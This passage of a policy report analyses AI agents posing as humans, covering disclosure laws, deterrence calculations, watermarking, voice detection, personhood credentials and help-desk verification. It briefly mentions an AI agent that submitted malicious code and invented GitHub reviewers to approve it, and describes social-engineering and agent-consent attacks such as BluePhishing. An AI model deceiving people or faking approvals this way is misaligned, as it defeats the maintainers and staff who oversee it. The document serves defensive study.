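Anonymity can also make enforcement harder. Stricke discusses First Amendment limits on using subpoenas to identify anonymous defendants. These limits protect people who post harsh reviews from companies that want to identify them. But under the same limits, someone suing over a bot may need evidence to learn who runs the account, and may be unable to get that evidence without first knowing who runs it.

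The judgment against Kramer does little to settle these questions, because he never appeared to raise a free-speech defence.

In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let it make political calls with AI-generated voices to mobile phones without the required consent, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). Its president argued that political speech deserved the same treatment as calls about package deliveries and doctor's appointments. FCC commissioner Anna Gomez replied that the change "would bring chaos so close to Election Day." An FCC spokesperson said the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request.

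The group has a point that the existing exceptions favour some messages over others. But a voter can't easily check an unexpected call just before an election, and the Biden calls showed how cheaply someone can exploit that.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could end some state disclosure laws before anyone enforces them. In 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their tax bill that would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt, this time in a defence bill. They argued that states must be free to use existing laws and develop new ones against AI risks (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In December President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge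 state AI laws in court.

States have continued to legislate, as California did with its customer-service law, AB 1609. The effect of a federal override on impersonation would depend on its wording. A ban on AI-specific rules could remove the duty to disclose a bot but leave in place ordinary fraud and consumer-protection laws, which attorneys general mostly use now.

### What does the lack of cases mean?

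The lack of enforcement cases may mean that businesses are complying. Regulators could test this by calling a random sample of companies covered by a disclosure law, asking ordinary customer questions and recording whether the AI discloses that it is an AI. The available evidence, from Staufer and colleagues' survey of AI agents and from *RealityTest*, doesn't suggest that disclosure is routine. However, neither study tested legal compliance, and a business can often stay silent without breaking any of these laws.

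Another possibility is that companies break the laws without anyone noticing. In that case, test calls would find many undisclosed AIs even though regulators had received few complaints. This is plausible for voice agents, because customers who mistake an AI for a human have no reason to complain.

Regulators may also know about violations and ignore them. Their complaint files would then contain credible reports that nobody followed up, which public-records requests could reveal. Staff numbers would help show whether an agency chose not to act or was unable to. Nothing in the known record shows this kind of neglect in California.

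The BOT Act's narrow scope probably explains its enforcement record better than any of these factors. The Biden calls used a fake voice to try to influence a vote, but the Act wouldn't have covered them even if they had been made in California, because they came by phone.

A count of disclosure cases is also a poor measure of how often criminals use AI agents to pose as humans. If police catch a thief whose AI agent posed as an employee, prosecutors will charge the thief with fraud or unauthorised access, which carry much heavier penalties. They might not charge the failure to disclose at all.

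## Would a duty to disclose change what an attacker does?

A professional intruder would probably ignore a duty to disclose. Someone who talks a help desk into resetting an employee's MFA already risks years in prison, so a small fine for hiding the AI adds little deterrence. The duty is more likely to influence callers who have less to gain, and the companies that rent out voice agents.

Sceptics argue that a disclosure law gives a thief no reason to reveal the AI. The thief has already decided to commit fraud and break into a computer system, usually believing that the police will never identify them, and hiding the AI makes the attack more likely to succeed. Nobody can fine the thief for failing to disclose unless the police identify them, and by then prosecutors have far more serious charges available.

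The least certain claim is that hiding the AI helps the attacker. If people treat an AI that says it is an AI much as they treat a human, an attacker can obey the disclosure law and still carry out the attack.

### Laws that already forbid the lie

Several US federal laws already apply to people who lie to get access, money or records.

| Law | What it forbids | Usual maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
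| Wire fraud statute | A scheme to get money or property through lies told by phone or online | 20 years |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Getting information from a computer without authorisation | 1 year, or 5 if done for financial gain |
| Aggravated identity theft statute | Using another person's identity in certain other crimes, including wire fraud | 2 years on top of the other sentence |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Lying to get a customer's records from a financial institution | 5 years |
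| Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006 | Lying to get someone's confidential phone records | 10 years |
| FTC impersonation rule | Posing as a government body, a business or someone who works for one | None, but the FTC can seek civil penalties |

These laws apply to whoever runs the scheme, whether that person lies in their own voice, hires a caller or uses an AI agent, and disclosing that the agent is an AI is no defence.

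The FTC's rule is the newest of the six and the closest to a general ban on impersonation. According to the FTC, the rule has applied since April 2024 and makes it unlawful to "materially and falsely pose as" a business or one of its officers, directly or by implication. The definitions reproduced by Lexaris include ordinary employees as "officers", so posing as Maria would count. But "materially" means likely to affect someone's choices or conduct regarding goods or services. An employee's MFA reset isn't obviously a good or a service, so the rule may not cover the help-desk call. The rule fits a fake Apple Support call to the owner of a stolen phone much better.

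The FTC's main argument for the rule in the Federal Register (2024) is that it helps get money back for victims, which had become harder after a Supreme Court decision. This helps once the FTC has found an impersonator with money, but the rule doesn't make impersonators easier to find.

### A calculation with invented numbers

An attacker who cares only about money would compare the expected gain from a call with its expected costs:

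expected profit = (gain × chance of success) − cost − (chance of punishment × penalty)

The table applies this to one call by each of three callers. All the numbers are invented except the $2,500 fine, which is the maximum under California's BOT Act. The intruder's penalty is the amount of money they would consider as bad as going to prison. The scammer makes thousands of calls, so their penalty is one call's share of that amount.

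| | Help-desk intruder | Mass phone scammer | Retailer's sales agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if the call works | $500,000 | $200 | $50 |
| Chance that it works | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Cost of the call | $100 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Chance of punishment | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Existing penalty | $1,000,000 | $500 | None |
| Expected profit | $4,900 | $1.40 | $0.90 |
| Expected profit with a $2,500 fine for hiding the AI | $4,887.50 | −$1.10 | −$24.10 |

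The fine costs the intruder an expected $12.50. The fine would have to be at least $980,000 to make the attack unprofitable. Doubling the chance of punishment to 1% would turn the $4,900 profit into a $100 loss.

In the formula, doubling the existing penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. But raising penalties achieves little when that chance is close to zero. If the intruder is in a country that won't cooperate and faces a 0.01% chance of punishment, the extra fine would have to be $98 million. Criminals also seem to respond less to penalties than the formula implies, since criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

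A larger penalty matters when the caller gains little from each call and has a real chance of having to pay. The retailer meets both conditions. The scammer also gains little from each call, but the table's result assumes that prosecutors can reach the scammer and prove a separate violation for each call. If the chance of punishment were one in 100,000, the expected fine would be only two and a half cents per call, and the scam would remain profitable.

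The table also leaves out the option of disclosing. A caller who discloses avoids the fine but may persuade fewer people, so the best choice depends on how listeners react.

### How do people react to an admitted AI?

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from human workers or chatbots. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. After the disclosure, customers were curt and thought the same bot knew less and cared less.

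A later experiment found a much smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with a Chinese freight platform whose voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers about jobs. When the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start of the call, drivers were about 11% less likely to respond. The two percentages measure different things, and the drivers also had more reason to listen, because the calls could bring them work. Help-desk workers are probably more like the drivers than like people who get unwanted sales calls, because helping callers is their job.

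Both experiments give an honest business a reason to stay silent about using AI if it can. In May 2026 a Brisbane radio host described a call from "Daniel", an AI property assistant that reportedly didn't say at first that it was an AI. The host took several minutes to realise, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). If rivals make calls like that, a company that discloses voluntarily may lose customers to them. A law that requires all of them to disclose removes that disadvantage.

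Businesses can also comply in ways that weaken the disclosure. In *Machines vs. Humans*, sales fell less when the bot disclosed later in the call, which is a good reason for the law to require disclosure at the start. Xu and colleagues found that adding filler words and interjections to the bot's speech made drivers respond more, even when it had disclosed that it was a bot. Drivers were also more likely to give information to the humanlike version, which is useful for arranging freight but would also help an impersonator.

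Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports on 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, which found that people who admitted using AI for their work lost trust, but people exposed by someone else lost more. The experiments tested trust in people who use AI, such as a professor who grades with it, not in AI callers. If the same holds for AI callers, a company that expects customers to find out has a reason to tell them first, but a thief who needs only one successful call does not.

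### Labels on chatbots

Newer experiments on text chatbots suggest that an AI label has little effect on persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. When the label also quoted the bot's instructions, which included persuading people and hiding that aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

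This is a poor test of what would happen if an AI that convincingly passes as human had to disclose what it is, because 98–99% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. But a help-desk worker who mistakes a voice agent for Maria would learn something important from an honest disclosure.

People seem to react more to learning what an AI is trying to do than to learning that it is an AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) also found that a basic AI label made no measurable difference, while a warning that the AI was sycophantic made people trust it slightly less. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants who saw an AI's manipulative tactics exposed trusted its intentions much less than those who didn't. A law can make a political campaign reveal its aims, but it won't get a thief to admit to wanting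 Maria's account in order to rob her employer.

Labels can still matter when they reveal that something is fake. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age* reports that an on-screen statement identifying a video as a deepfake significantly reduced trust in it, but a small percentage of the student participants still trusted the videos enough to comply with the requests in them.

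The invented example shows why it matters how much disclosure lowers a caller's chance of success. The table below gives each caller's expected profit from one call, using the 11% and 80% reductions from the two call experiments as rough low and high estimates.

| | Help-desk intruder | Mass phone scammer | Retailer's sales agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the AI and risk the fine | $4,887.50 | −$1.10 | −$24.10 |
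| Disclose, with success down 11% | $3,800 | $1.18 | $0.79 |
| Disclose, with success down 80% | −$3,100 | −$0.20 | $0.10 |

The intruder does best by hiding the AI and the retailer by disclosing it, whether disclosure puts off few people or many. If it puts off few victims, the scammer does best by admitting to using an AI and carrying on with the scam, so the law would be obeyed without preventing the fraud. The scammer gives up only if disclosure puts off most victims.

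### An honest AI with a false employer

A caller that says "I am the finance director's AI assistant" can satisfy a disclosure law and still be lying about working for the finance director. The disclosure can help the attacker, because it explains why the voice sounds artificial and why the director isn't on the line.

Disclosure also doesn't necessarily undo the effect of other tricks, such as voice cloning. *Digital Lyrebirds*, an experiment published in 2024, used an investment game to test whether people would trust an AI partner. They trusted it more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice, and the researchers found no evidence that disclosing the AI weakened this effect. An attacker would be more likely to clone a boss's voice than the listener's, so the experiment only suggests that a cloned voice can still increase trust when people know they are dealing with an AI.

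Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (November 2026) shows how a false claim about an AI's owner could lead to a break-in without any claim to be human. The attack uses Microsoft's system for giving AI agents their own accounts in a company's cloud. The attacker asks someone at the company to connect what looks like a legitimate agent, and that person approves the request on a genuine Microsoft page. The attacker can then create up to 250 agent accounts without stealing a password, according to Antipov's *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (2026).

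The request is openly for an AI agent, so the employee would learn nothing new from an AI label. The employee needs to know who controls the agent and what it will be able to do. The software may not even be an AI agent, since an ordinary program could probably use the accounts just as well.

Proofpoint has found no evidence that BluePhishing has been used in real attacks, although the headline of *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes it to criminals. Criminals do use simpler versions of the idea. *AI hype becomes the latest weapon in cybercrime* (Sandle, 2026) describes a Microsoft report on attackers who use well-known AI brands to disguise malicious links and files as AI tools, updates or access requests. As employees get used to approving real agents, a request from a fake one will look less unusual.

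### What could a disclosure law still add?

If all lawful AI callers disclose, an AI caller that doesn't is suspicious. Suppose a help desk gets 100 calls: 79 from humans, 20 from honest AI assistants and one from a thief's AI agent. If none of the AIs disclose, a caller that a worker recognises as an AI has only a 1 in 21 chance of being the thief's agent. If the 20 assistants disclose, an AI caller that doesn't must be the thief's.

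But the worker still has to recognise it, and most people can't do that reliably by ear. Callers who don't disclose also become more believable as humans. Once the honest assistants disclose, the share of humans among callers who say nothing about AI rises from 79% to almost 99% (79 out of 80). Psychologists have found a similar effect with news headlines, where warnings on some false stories made people more inclined to believe those without a warning. So general compliance could make the thief's agent harder to notice, unless workers ask every caller or have some other way to identify an AI.

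A disclosure law can also create an offence that doesn't require proof that anyone lost money, but this has limited use against intruders. The wire fraud statute already covers schemes that fail, and the Supreme Court said in 1999 that prosecutors don't have to prove damage to the victim. Attempting a break-in is also a crime.

The benefit is greater for civil regulators. If investigators found recordings of thousands of calls in which an AI agent claims to be human and asks people about their employer, they might suspect that the operator was gathering information for attacks but be unable to prove it. The recordings would be enough to show a violation of a broad disclosure law, but not of most current US laws, because nobody was selling anything.

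The best argument for these laws is that the threat of a penalty can influence the companies that supply the technology, even if it doesn't deter the criminals who use it. AnonyMousKIT's operators rented their voice agent from a commercial provider, and the magician who cloned Biden's voice used a commercial service. Such companies have offices, bank accounts and customers that they could lose by breaking the law.

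An attacker can avoid disclosure rules by running an open-weight model or renting one from a foreign company that ignores them. But that takes extra effort, and some criminals will settle for emails or give up.

### Should providers answer for their customers?

In 2024 the FTC asked for comments on a rule that would have made companies share responsibility for unlawful impersonation if they provided goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that customers would use them for it. Legal Dive noted that the rule could affect AI tool suppliers and the payment platforms impersonators use to collect money.

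Industry groups objected that the proposal would force companies to look for misuse of their products and would discourage useful new ones. The FTC had said the change would create no compliance costs because helping others to deceive was already illegal. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed this with some justification, since a company that can be liable for what it should have known will spend money to find out. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the provision "at this time" (Federal Register, 2024). It went ahead separately with a hearing on whether to ban the impersonation of individuals.

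A year later the FTC moved further away from holding toolmakers responsible by setting aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could generate fake product reviews. The complaint had accused Rytr of giving its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*). The agency objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). It said it would still pursue those who use AI to break the law.

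That reasoning is weaker for a voice-agent provider. Rytr produced text that a user might or might not post. A provider that hosts a voice agent runs the deceptive conversation on its own systems and may keep a transcript. That gives it a much better chance of noticing the fraud, though reviewing customers' calls would raise privacy problems.

Regulators could hold providers responsible in several ways.

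| Approach | What the provider must do | Where it stands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for knowing help | Stop serving a customer it knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, is breaking the rules | In force for US telemarketing | Hard to prove what the provider knew |
| Liability for what it should have known | Look for signs of impersonation and act on them | Dropped by the FTC in 2024 | May burden small companies and honest customers |
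| Customer checks | Find out who the customer is before providing the service | FCC rules require it of phone carriers | Criminals can use stolen identities or front companies |
| Built-in disclosure | Make the agent say that it is an AI | In force in the EU | The agent can still lie about whom it represents |

Liability for knowingly helping a fraud is the easiest to defend, because it punishes only providers that knew about the fraud or deliberately avoided finding out. But it probably would not have applied to AnonyMousKIT's supplier, which may have seen only a small customer making about five calls a week.

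Customer checks could do more if they covered who the agent claims to be as well as who is paying for it. A provider could require evidence that a customer works for Apple before letting the customer's agent introduce itself as Apple Support. That would address the false claim to be authorised, but it would work best for famous brands. A provider has no practical way to know whether an agent calling as "Maria from accounts" represents her, because thousands of companies employ a Maria.

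Even imperfect checks make calls more expensive. In the invented example, raising the cost of a call from 10 cents to $2 would turn the mass scammer's profit of $1.40 per call into a loss of 50 cents. The help-desk intruder would still expect to make almost $4,900.

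## Can technology show whether a caller is a human or an AI?

Current technology can confirm that a caller is an AI if its operator is honest, but it can't reliably expose an AI that poses as human. AI companies can hide a signal in the voices their software generates, and an agent can carry proof of who operates it, but a criminal can avoid both by choosing other software. Voice detectors and credentials issued only to people don't rely on the criminal's honesty, but detectors raise many false alarms, and people can lend their credentials to an AI.

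### Watermarks in synthetic speech

A speech watermark is an inaudible pattern that software adds to a synthetic voice. A matching program later searches the audio for the pattern. Some watermarks carry a short message, such as a code for the company that generated the voice. Others, called zero-bit watermarks, carry no message, so the program can only check whether the watermark is present.

A watermark can help during a call only if the company that generates the voice adds it, the help desk's phone system checks for it, and it survives the phone network. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so it cuts off any part of the watermark outside that range. Mobile networks also compress speech. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) explains that a watermark consists of information people can't hear, which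 compression software is designed to discard.

Recent research focuses on neural codecs, which use AI to reduce speech to a compact code and then generate it again from that code. Because the output is newly generated sound, this damages a watermark more than ordinary compression does, according to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026). In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) note that existing watermarks added after the speech is generated fail under neural codecs and noise-removal software, and they propose a sturdier one. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) got promising results by training a watermarking system with two efficient codecs, which also helped its watermarks survive codecs not used in training.

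These results suggest that engineers could build a watermark that survives a phone call, since an ordinary phone line does less damage than a neural codec, but they don't show that the watermarks in today's commercial AI voices would survive one.

Companies can also attach a cryptographically signed provenance record to an audio file, stating what software made the file and when. The signature lets others detect any changes. The record is useful for a voice message sent as a file, but a phone call transmits only sound, so the record never reaches the listener.

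A watermark shows only that a voice is synthetic, so a human thief using a clone of Maria's voice could trigger the same warning as a voice agent. An employee with a disability who speaks through a synthetic voice could trigger it too, although the EU's marking rules exempt that kind of assistive technology, and California's exempt it until 2029.

### Laws that require marking

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to offer a way to detect the marks. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), providers of older systems had until 2 December, and breaking the marking rule carries the same maximum fine as breaking the EU's disclosure rule.

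Companies can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to show that they comply. The law firm PLMJ lists signed metadata and a hard-to-remove watermark among the code's methods, with logs of generated content as a supplement. A log wouldn't warn a help-desk worker, but it could later help investigators who have a recording of the call prove that the caller's voice was synthetic. Anthropic has signed the code and began marking Claude's output worldwide in August, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026).

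The European Commission interprets the marking duty as covering what AI agents say and write to people. It would exempt unrecorded live output only if marking isn't technically feasible and the listener knows the content is AI-generated. A voice agent that poses as human fails the second condition. The duty excludes source code, so an agent like the one in the July incident could submit a malicious change without a mark, but its emails to the maintainers would need one.

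Even if a call were perfectly marked, the worker who answered it would have no reason to check. The Commission says people must get the detection result by "first exposure", but it interprets this as the moment they decide to check and open a detector. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people can't access the detectors. The Commission hopes for a standard detector that runs on people's own devices and reads every provider's marks. A phone system with such a detector could check every call automatically, which would answer much of Ball's objection.

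California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires a hidden disclosure in synthetic audio, images and video, but not text. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also offer the public a free tool for reading it. Later in August, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California’s AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that detection tools were missing.

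California rewrote its AI transparency law on 30 September with SB 1000. The law had covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users and now covers any that are publicly accessible in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). SB 1000 also renamed the required "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, because when the tool finds no disclosure, the voice could be human or could come from software that doesn't mark its output.

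The tool accepts an uploaded recording or a link, so it suits a suspicious voicemail better than a live call. Providers must also let other software use the tool, so a company could connect its phone system to it. The state doesn't require phone companies to do anything similar. Large online platforms have additional duties from January 2027, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, but the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) doesn't count telecommunications services as large online platforms. The penalty for violating the Act is $5,000 per day.

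The bill's author conceded that some marking methods can't yet withstand file compression or attempts to fake a mark, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

A larger problem is that attackers can use software that adds no mark. In comments on a draft of the EU code, the human-rights group WITNESS (2026) warned that people who set out to spread disinformation would face "zero friction". It proposed that developers train marking into a model before releasing it, and that anyone who modifies or hosts the model preserve the marks where possible. That would stop people who use whatever model is available, but someone skilled enough to retrain a model might be able to remove the marking.

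The laws could do more about criminals who rent a voice agent, as AnonyMousKIT's operators did, because a compliant provider would mark the audio even if the customer objected. But the phone owners would still have needed something on their end to read the mark.

### Automatic voice detectors

A voice detector can work without a watermark. Its developers train a model on many real and synthetic recordings until it learns the differences between them, some of which people can't hear. The model scores each new recording, and the operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more synthetic voices but also flags more real ones.

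Researchers often report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic voices it misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports an average of 2.14% across eight public test sets. An earlier system, trained on about six times as much audio, averaged 3.94%. The newer detector also flagged about 92% of clips generated by MiniMax, a commercial service, but that test included no real voices, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

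Detectors do much worse on recordings that differ from their training data. In *AUDDT* (2025), a test of one detector on many datasets, accuracy averaged 71% on speech and fell almost to chance on some recordings made outside a studio. The detector also tended to flag real speech as fake when software had cleaned it up. Phones and meeting apps routinely remove background noise, so a help desk's detector could flag a real employee calling from a noisy street.

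*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that better detectors won't solve the problem of identifying synthetic voices, because no training set can include every future voice generator, microphone and phone connection, and because some synthetic speech will become statistically indistinguishable from real speech as it improves. This is a persuasive argument that detection can't be perfect, but a company that retrains its detector often might still catch most of the voices that criminals use at any given time. Researchers haven't solved the problem yet, and *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a survey from November, still ranks voices from unfamiliar generators as the hardest to detect.

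*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most detectors are also built to analyse a complete recording. A help desk worker needs an answer before approving a reset, so benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well detectors perform on live calls.

Even an accurate detector, like an accurate human listener, raises mostly false alarms when few callers are AIs. Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 comes from an AI, and a detector flags 95% of AI callers and 2% of human ones. Among 100,000 calls, it flags 95 of the 100 AIs and 1,998 of the 99,900 humans, so about 1 alarm in 22 is correct. The other rows of the table each change one assumption, except the last, which assumes that the detector is right 71% of the time about both kinds of caller.

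| Per 100,000 calls | AIs flagged | Humans flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 1,998 | 1 in 22 |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 95 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| AI callers rise to 1 in 100 | 950 | 1,980 | About 1 in 3 |
| Detector is right 71% of the time | 71 | 28,971 | 1 in 409 |

A detector whose alarms are wrong 21 times out of 22 can still be useful, depending on what the worker does after an alarm. Hanging up would cut off almost 2,000 employees and customers. But if the worker only runs an extra three-minute identity check, the 2,093 alarms would take about 105 hours to handle, or a little over an hour for each AI caller flagged. That is a small burden compared with a break-in. But if a three-minute check can expose an impostor, the help desk could run it on everyone who asks for a reset, and catch human thieves too.

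A detector doesn't need the attacker's cooperation, but the attacker chooses the audio it analyzes. A new voice generator may be unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a hired human caller, like those BlackFile used, has a real voice.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposed a credential that people could use to prove they are human, instead of leaving others to detect AIs. An issuer first checks that the user is a real person who hasn't already received one of its credentials. When an online service later requests proof, the user's device shows that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is.

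A caller can prove that they hold a personhood credential, without revealing who they are, by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Blockchain projects had already used similar systems to stop one person from posing as many, according to *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such credentials for ordinary users. Because each person gets one credential, a service can also limit how many accounts a person opens.

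The best-known system in use is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its app was available in more than 150 countries by October 2026, but people still have to visit an Orb, a device that scans their irises, to get its "Proof of Human" credential (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). The number of countries is therefore a poor guide to how many people can get the credential. World has also launched tools for banks that combine cryptographic credentials with liveness checks, which test whether a live person is present (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

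One privacy objection is that the issuer has to examine the user at enrolment, even though a zero-knowledge proof hides the user's identity from the service. If the issuer scans the user's irises, a leak would expose data that the user can't change. A government office could issue credentials from existing identity records instead, but some people will be reluctant to let a government decide who may prove that they are human online.

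Credentials can also exclude people who live far from an Orb, have no smartphone or refuse a biometric scan. For a help desk, this is a security problem as well as a fairness problem. Maria is calling because she has lost her phone, and if her credential was on it, she can't use it to prove anything. The company has to offer her another way to regain access, which a thief can also request.

The hardest objection to answer is that people can lend or sell their credentials to someone who runs an AI agent, which then passes as human. A service can reduce this by limiting the accounts per credential and requiring a new liveness check each time. These measures would seriously hamper a fraud that needs thousands of accounts. But an attacker trying to get into one company may need only one credential, and could get it by enrolling, since the attacker is also a person.

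World has outlined checks for AI agents that act on a person's behalf, which makes sense for honest assistants. But if an agent can use its owner's credential, the credential shows only that some human is behind the caller, not whether that human is Maria, because it hides the holder's name. That anonymity protects someone posting on a forum, but it makes the credential a poor basis for an MFA reset.

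Personhood credentials could do more against an agent that invents several people. If GitHub had required one for each new account, the agent in the July incident would have had to obtain a credential before opening the two accounts it used to endorse its own code. An ordinary sign-up check helped stop Mythos 5 in one later simulation, so a stronger check would probably stop some agents.

### Signed identities for honest agents

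An honest agent can use a digital signature to prove who operates it. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, the agent's operator publishes one cryptographic key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent signs its requests to a website with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce the signature without the secret key.

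*Identity Management for Agentic AI* compares Web Bot Auth, a system in which agents sign their traffic, to a passport. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Cloudflare, which protects websites, was recognising agents that do this. Other bot-detection companies have also started to support Web Bot Auth, according to *FP-Agent* (2026).

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that each request identify the agent making it, whom the agent represents and its purpose, and include a token linking the agent to its user's existing account. Unlike watermarks, voice detectors and personhood credentials, this can provide evidence that the agent is authorised. The token could show a website that Maria sent the assistant, if the website trusts the token's issuer.

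Technical methods for identifying AI agents don't yet work well for phone calls. *AI Identity* (2026) describes two widely used standards, one for agents that communicate with other agents and one for agents that use software tools. Neither gives a person who answers the phone a way to check whether the caller is an AI. Phone companies have separate ways to authenticate a caller's number, but these don't show whether the caller is an AI either.

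Agent identifiers also cover only the agents whose operators enrol them, and *FP-Agent* notes that some browsing agents don't identify themselves. Researchers are testing whether websites can instead recognise these agents by their technical traces and behaviour. This doesn't require the operator's consent, but an operator who wants to hide an agent can alter the traces.

Websites can encourage developers to enrol their agents by giving identified agents more access and restricting anonymous ones. This works on companies that make shopping assistants, because they want their assistants to reach as many shops as possible. But a thief's agent can avoid the restrictions by posing as a human, since people don't sign their requests either. A website that refused all unsigned requests would lose its human customers.

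A valid signature doesn't prove good intentions. Criminals can enrol their own agent under an innocent name or, as in the BluePhishing demonstration, make an agent they control look like a legitimate company's. The signature also doesn't prove that an AI is involved because, as *Proof-of-Agentness* points out, an ordinary script can use the same key.

### Which methods need the attacker's cooperation?

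Watermarks and agent identifiers work only if the attacker or the company that supplies the attacker's software cooperates. Voice detectors don't need that cooperation, and neither do personhood credentials if the service turns away anyone without one. But personhood credentials depend on their holders not lending or selling them.

The difference matters in the known cases. The table gives the method with the best chance of helping in each.

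| Case | Method | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| AnonyMousKIT's calls to phone owners | Watermark | A provider that marks its voices, and a phone that checks for the mark |
| The fake lawyer who called Fideuram's chairman | Voice detector | A cloned voice that the detector can recognise over the phone |
| The invented software reviewers on GitHub | Personhood credential | A credential check at sign-up, and no borrowed credential |
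| The fake IT colleague who called Odido | None | The caller was human |

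## Which checks stop an impersonator, human or machine?

An organisation can stop many impersonators by checking whether they are entitled to what they ask for, without finding out whether they are human. A test for AI would not have caught the man who called Odido, because he was human, but a call to the real IT department would have exposed him.

Such checks take up honest callers' time, and they work only if staff don't make exceptions. The checks are hardest to get right when a caller has lost the phone or security key that normally proves who they are.

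### A safer procedure for the help desk

Suppose a caller again gives Maria's name, says she has lost her phone and asks for an MFA reset. The help desk worker shouldn't rely on questions that only Maria should be able to answer. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider often makes several calls, first to learn what a help desk asks for before a reset, and then to collect the answers from employees and help desks. Google Cloud suggests asking for knowledge that only insiders have, or doing a live check of the person. Insider knowledge is a weak safeguard, since BlackFile stole entire staff directories.

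The worker should instead end the call and ring Maria back on a number the company already has. Mandiant advises help desks to do this before every password reset requested by phone. Calling back delays an honest caller by a few minutes, but it defeats a false caller ID, a voice clone and an AI agent because the call goes to whoever controls Maria's number.

But the number on file may belong to the phone Maria has lost, and a thief who has it could answer. Scattered Spider has also persuaded mobile carriers to transfer employees' numbers to SIM cards it controlled. After such a transfer, a call-back would reach the attacker. The help desk needs a second number or another way to identify her.

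At times of heightened risk, Mandiant recommends a live video call in which the employee holds a government ID next to their face. If that isn't possible, the employee may have to come in person. The video check is the only part of this procedure that better AI directly weakens, as the deepfake at Arup showed. An office visit avoids that problem but is a serious burden for remote employees.

Next, Maria's manager should approve the reset. This stops an attacker who controls Maria's number or has fooled the worker, as long as the worker finds the manager's contact details in company records. At Fideuram, a second person confirmed the transfer, but the fraudsters had supplied him. An honest caller may have to wait if the manager is asleep or on holiday, so the company needs deputies who can approve resets.

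Software projects can use the same rule. Mandiant recommends at least two approvals for changes to protected parts of a code repository. The agent in the July incident invented a reviewer to endorse its own code, so an approval should count only if it comes from someone the project already trusts to approve changes.

For an administrator's account, the help desk could also delay the reset by several hours. The delay removes the urgency that attackers mainly rely on and gives the real account holder time to object. Apple's Stolen Device Protection for iPhones uses a shorter delay. When it is on, anyone changing the account password away from the owner's usual locations must pass two face or fingerprint scans an hour apart. A longer delay could make Maria lose a day's work, so it makes sense only for accounts that could be used to do a lot of damage.

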